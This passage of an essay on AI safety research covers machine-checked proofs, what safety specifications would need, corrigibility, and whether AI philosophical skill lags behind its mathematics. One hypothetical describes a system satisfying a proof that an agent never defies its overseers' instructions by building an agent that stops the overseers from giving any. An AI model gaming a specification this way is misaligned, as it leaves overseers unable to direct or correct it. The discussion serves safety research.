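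Five physicists checked that the formal statement of another OpenAI result, on the equations of particle physics known as Yang–Mills theory, matched the problem. They accepted the result even though, as they put it in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof. They could accept it because physicists had spent decades working out what the problem was.

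Safety has no statement like that. Suppose researchers ask for a proof that an agent never acts against its overseers' instructions. A system might satisfy this by designing an agent that prevents its overseers from giving any. Lean would accept the proof even though the agent would be dangerous. An expert would probably catch this example, since the 2015 conditions for corrigibility already forbid an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. A flaw in a hundred pages of definitions would be much harder to find. If an untrusted AI wrote those definitions, people would need another way to judge them, such as a debate between AI systems.

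How well people need to understand a proof depends on what it is for. A certificate that a controller keeps an insulin dose within limits is useful even if nobody can read it. MIRI wanted theories that would guide designers, as Shannon's account of perfect chess does in a few sentences. Alpöge's attempts to have Claude write out its proof for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages, and a theory of corrigibility in that form wouldn't give designers much guidance.

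### How much time machine proofs could save

By proving theorems, AI systems could speed up even the chains of research that extra people can't. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If the 25-year projects in Soares's example consisted mainly of proving hard theorems, each might now take months.

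Yang–Mills theory suggests that AI systems are most likely to succeed where mathematicians have already laid out a programme and the main obstacle is its complexity. OpenAI's proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten sees no obvious obstacle in that programme except its complexity, and thinks ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. The second half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, has no such programme, and Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

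Work on debate looks more like the first half. Its theorists have a framework and a list of gaps, and may mainly lack people to fill them. Work on logical counterfactuals looks more like the second half, or worse, because its researchers, unlike physicists, don't agree on what they want to prove.

### Whether philosophy will lag behind

Wei Dai worries that AI systems will become very good at mathematics and coding well before they become good at philosophy. In a recent interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he discussed whether this lag is inevitable. If it is, people could soon have systems that can prove any theorem they are given but can't identify which theorems matter. One reason to expect the lag is that developers can train a system on millions of proofs that a computer has marked right or wrong, but they have nothing similar for arguments about population ethics.

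A philosopher who moved into AI safety gave Dai a more hopeful answer in an online exchange. The philosopher argued that developers should build corrigible assistants that don't act on philosophical views of their own. Such an assistant could set out every position on a question, the best objections to each, the replies, and the objections to those replies. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of these arguments, and they make mistakes that later philosophers have to find. On this view, people don't need to solve the hard questions before they build powerful AI, because they can solve them afterwards with much better help.

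Dai replied that the map grows exponentially. If each argument has three serious objections, and each objection has three replies, the tenth round alone contains about 59,000 arguments. Someone has to judge which of them deserve attention, and philosophers who have read the same arguments often draw opposite conclusions. Dai also expects many people to be tempted to let the AI systems decide, especially if faster technological progress keeps raising urgent new questions.

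The philosopher's plan is reasonable for questions that can wait, such as how to weigh the interests of very large future populations. It doesn't help with corrigibility, because people would need to know what a corrigible assistant is, and be able to build one, before they could safely ask it for help.
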